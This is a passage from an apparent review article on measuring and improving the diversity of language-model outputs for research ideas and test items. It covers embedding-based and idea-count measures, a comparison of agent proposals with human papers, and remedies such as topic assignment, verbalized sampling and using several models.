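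Schaeffer and colleagues show that the embeddings of generated text can become much more varied without a matching rise in the measured number of ideas. When they told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions in which the metaphors' embeddings spread out rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas per topic, based on a model's labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The true number is uncertain because the labeller couldn't classify about 40% of the new metaphors, compared with 20% of the originals. Even so, the near-tripling of the embedding measure clearly can't be used to estimate how many ideas the models added.

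Answer format can also distort entropy. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own collection of time metaphors, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but some models had listed several metaphors in one answer. When the researchers counted only the answers that committed to one metaphor, the figure fell to 1.86.

A duplicate check can also remove new ideas. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Suppose a new idea has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.8 against any one unrelated idea. After 200 unrelated ideas, the chance that it has been wrongly counted as a duplicate is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Some of the levelling-off at 200 may therefore come from the check itself. Reworded duplicates that the check missed would instead raise the count, so 200 is a rough figure.

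For test items, a team can also compare models' answers, as Yuan and colleagues did with BenchMaker. If the same models fail both a question about a drug and a question about fertiliser, the second adds little. Research ideas have no answers to compare, so somebody has to read a sample.

### How ideas can be novel while a field narrows

A novelty rating compares an idea with earlier work, so it doesn't measure whether other people are about to propose the same idea. Suppose 100 laboratories each ask a model for a research idea, and the model draws on the same ten unpublished ideas each time. Every laboratory receives a novel idea, but together they have at most ten distinct projects, where 100 researchers working alone might have had 60.

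In the 2024 study, the model's ideas got higher novelty ratings than the experts' ideas, even though the model kept repeating itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a similar result for fiction, where AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made them more alike.

IdeaTaste compares the range of a model's proposals with that of a research community. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields, including code generation, and compared their proposals with the papers published in 2026. They tested six models, usually with 300 proposals for each combination of model, field and method. A language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The diversity score is the proportion of this content that a document does not share with its closest neighbours,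 with more weight on the parts that rarely match.

No set of proposals was as diverse as the human papers. The closest came from K2 Horizon, an open model from September 2026, whose proposals on machine learning systems scored 84.6, compared with 85.0 for the human papers. The real gap is probably wider, because the human score comes from 5,188 papers, and a document is more likely to have a close neighbour in a set that large than in a set of 300.

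In a separate analysis, Zhong and colleagues labelled the task and method in each document on automated research. They used as many proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash as there were human papers:

| Source | Distinct tasks | Distinct methods | Distinct pairs of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents told only the field | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents with the list of common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
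| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with a topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

The agents in the last row produced more distinct pairs than the human researchers, but covered only about half of the human work when pairs are weighted by how often people used them. A system can therefore produce many different ideas and still miss large areas that people work on.

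Some of those missing regions may not matter, since fashion partly drives what a community studies. But the ideas that only the agents proposed don't look like opportunities that researchers missed. In a blind review of 96 proposals and 96 papers, proposals with no human counterpart averaged 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that matched a paper. Human papers averaged 70.7, though they had the advantage of hindsight.

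These experiments measure what models produce under test conditions, so they don't show that a real field has become narrower. Researchers can reject or change what a model suggests, and they also use several models and bring their own interests to the prompt.

### What helps, and what it costs

#### Assigning topics

Choosing a topic at random for each request takes little effort and can make the output much more varied. When Zhong and colleagues assigned each agent a topic in proportion to how often it appears in the literature, K2 Horizon's diversity score for proposals on machine learning systems rose from 48.6 to 82.8. Letting later agents read earlier proposals added less than two points.

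Assigning topics made the proposals more varied, but whether it lowered their quality is unknown because the reviewers' scores are not broken down by method. It barely raised a separate measure of how much of the human papers' content the proposals anticipated, from 0.9 to 1.2. The human papers score 13.6 against one another.

Topics also have to vary what the questions test. When BenchMaker drew random attributes for its mathematics questions, the wording became more varied but the skills they required did not.

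#### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If a model's most likely answer is too typical, a team can ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized sampling* also asks the model to state a probability for each one, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that the most typical reply to this request is a varied set, while a model asked for one joke will most typically give one particular joke.

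*Verbalized Sampling* compares the methods on creative writing. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), so higher means more varied:

| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, a plain list provides most of the gain. In human ratings, the list provided nearly all the gain for jokes but very little for stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters gave stories 2.74 for variety when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote a list and 3.06 when the list included probabilities.

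Compared with single answers, the basic version with probabilities lowered a judge's quality score by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones, about twice the loss from a plain list. When the models reasoned first, the loss almost disappeared for smaller models, and larger ones scored slightly higher than with single answers.

An independent test was less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model can produce. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the prompt asked for all the answers, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. A team should probably ask for a plain list first, and add probabilities only if they help on its own task.

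The evidence on test questions is indirect. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, another model answered them, and the researchers trained a small model on the results. The small model's average accuracy on three existing tests was 27.2% without this training, 26.1% after training on problems written one at a time, 30.5% with lists and 32.7% with probabilities. It seems to have learned more from more varied problems, but the researchers didn't count the skills the problems covered or check the problems as test items.

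#### Changing the prompt or the training

Asking for originality reduces repetition somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their strongest prompts lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable metaphors from 48% to about 35%, but they did not measure whether the metaphors got worse.

Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models for variety, so that users don't have to choose special settings. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as keeping rare but good answers in the training data or rewarding novelty directly. Schaeffer and colleagues object that *Artificial Hivemind* tested only one sampling method and no training remedy, so it can't show that training is necessary. Whether it is necessary matters little in practice to a team that uses other companies' models, because the team can change only its prompts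 and its choice of models.

#### Using several generators

Using several models should help most when they tend to produce different outputs. Jiang and colleagues doubt that combining models gives real variety, but it may give more than they suggest. In their results, the least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as answers that express different ideas. The most similar pairs reached 0.82, so a team should compare models' outputs before paying for a second model.

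More varied texts also reduced self-bias in the translation study, at least when the models did not grade their own tests. But several generators can still miss the same kinds of material, and just pooling their output won't show what is missing.

#### Human seeds and searching for gaps

People can supply the starting points themselves. For example, a doctor might list the mistakes that colleagues make when reading clinical trials. This is a good way to cover areas that models neglect. For research ideas, however, Artiles and colleagues point out that people's starting points tend to come from areas that researchers already think about.

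One study compared 300 ideas from a search for unusual combinations of building blocks with sets from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one version, each model wrote all 300 combinations in a single context, so it could see what it had already used. The search still produced a more diverse set than either model, and its average human rating matched the best competitor's.

This comparison favours the search, because the main diversity measure counts shared building blocks and the search chooses those blocks. The ranking also rewards distance from existing researchers but not from the other ideas in the set, so two selected ideas can share two of their three blocks. A team filling gaps in its own collection could lower an idea's score for each block that the collection already uses often. The same method would work for test items, with skills in place of building blocks, if someone checks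 that the fertiliser question isn't counted as a new skill.
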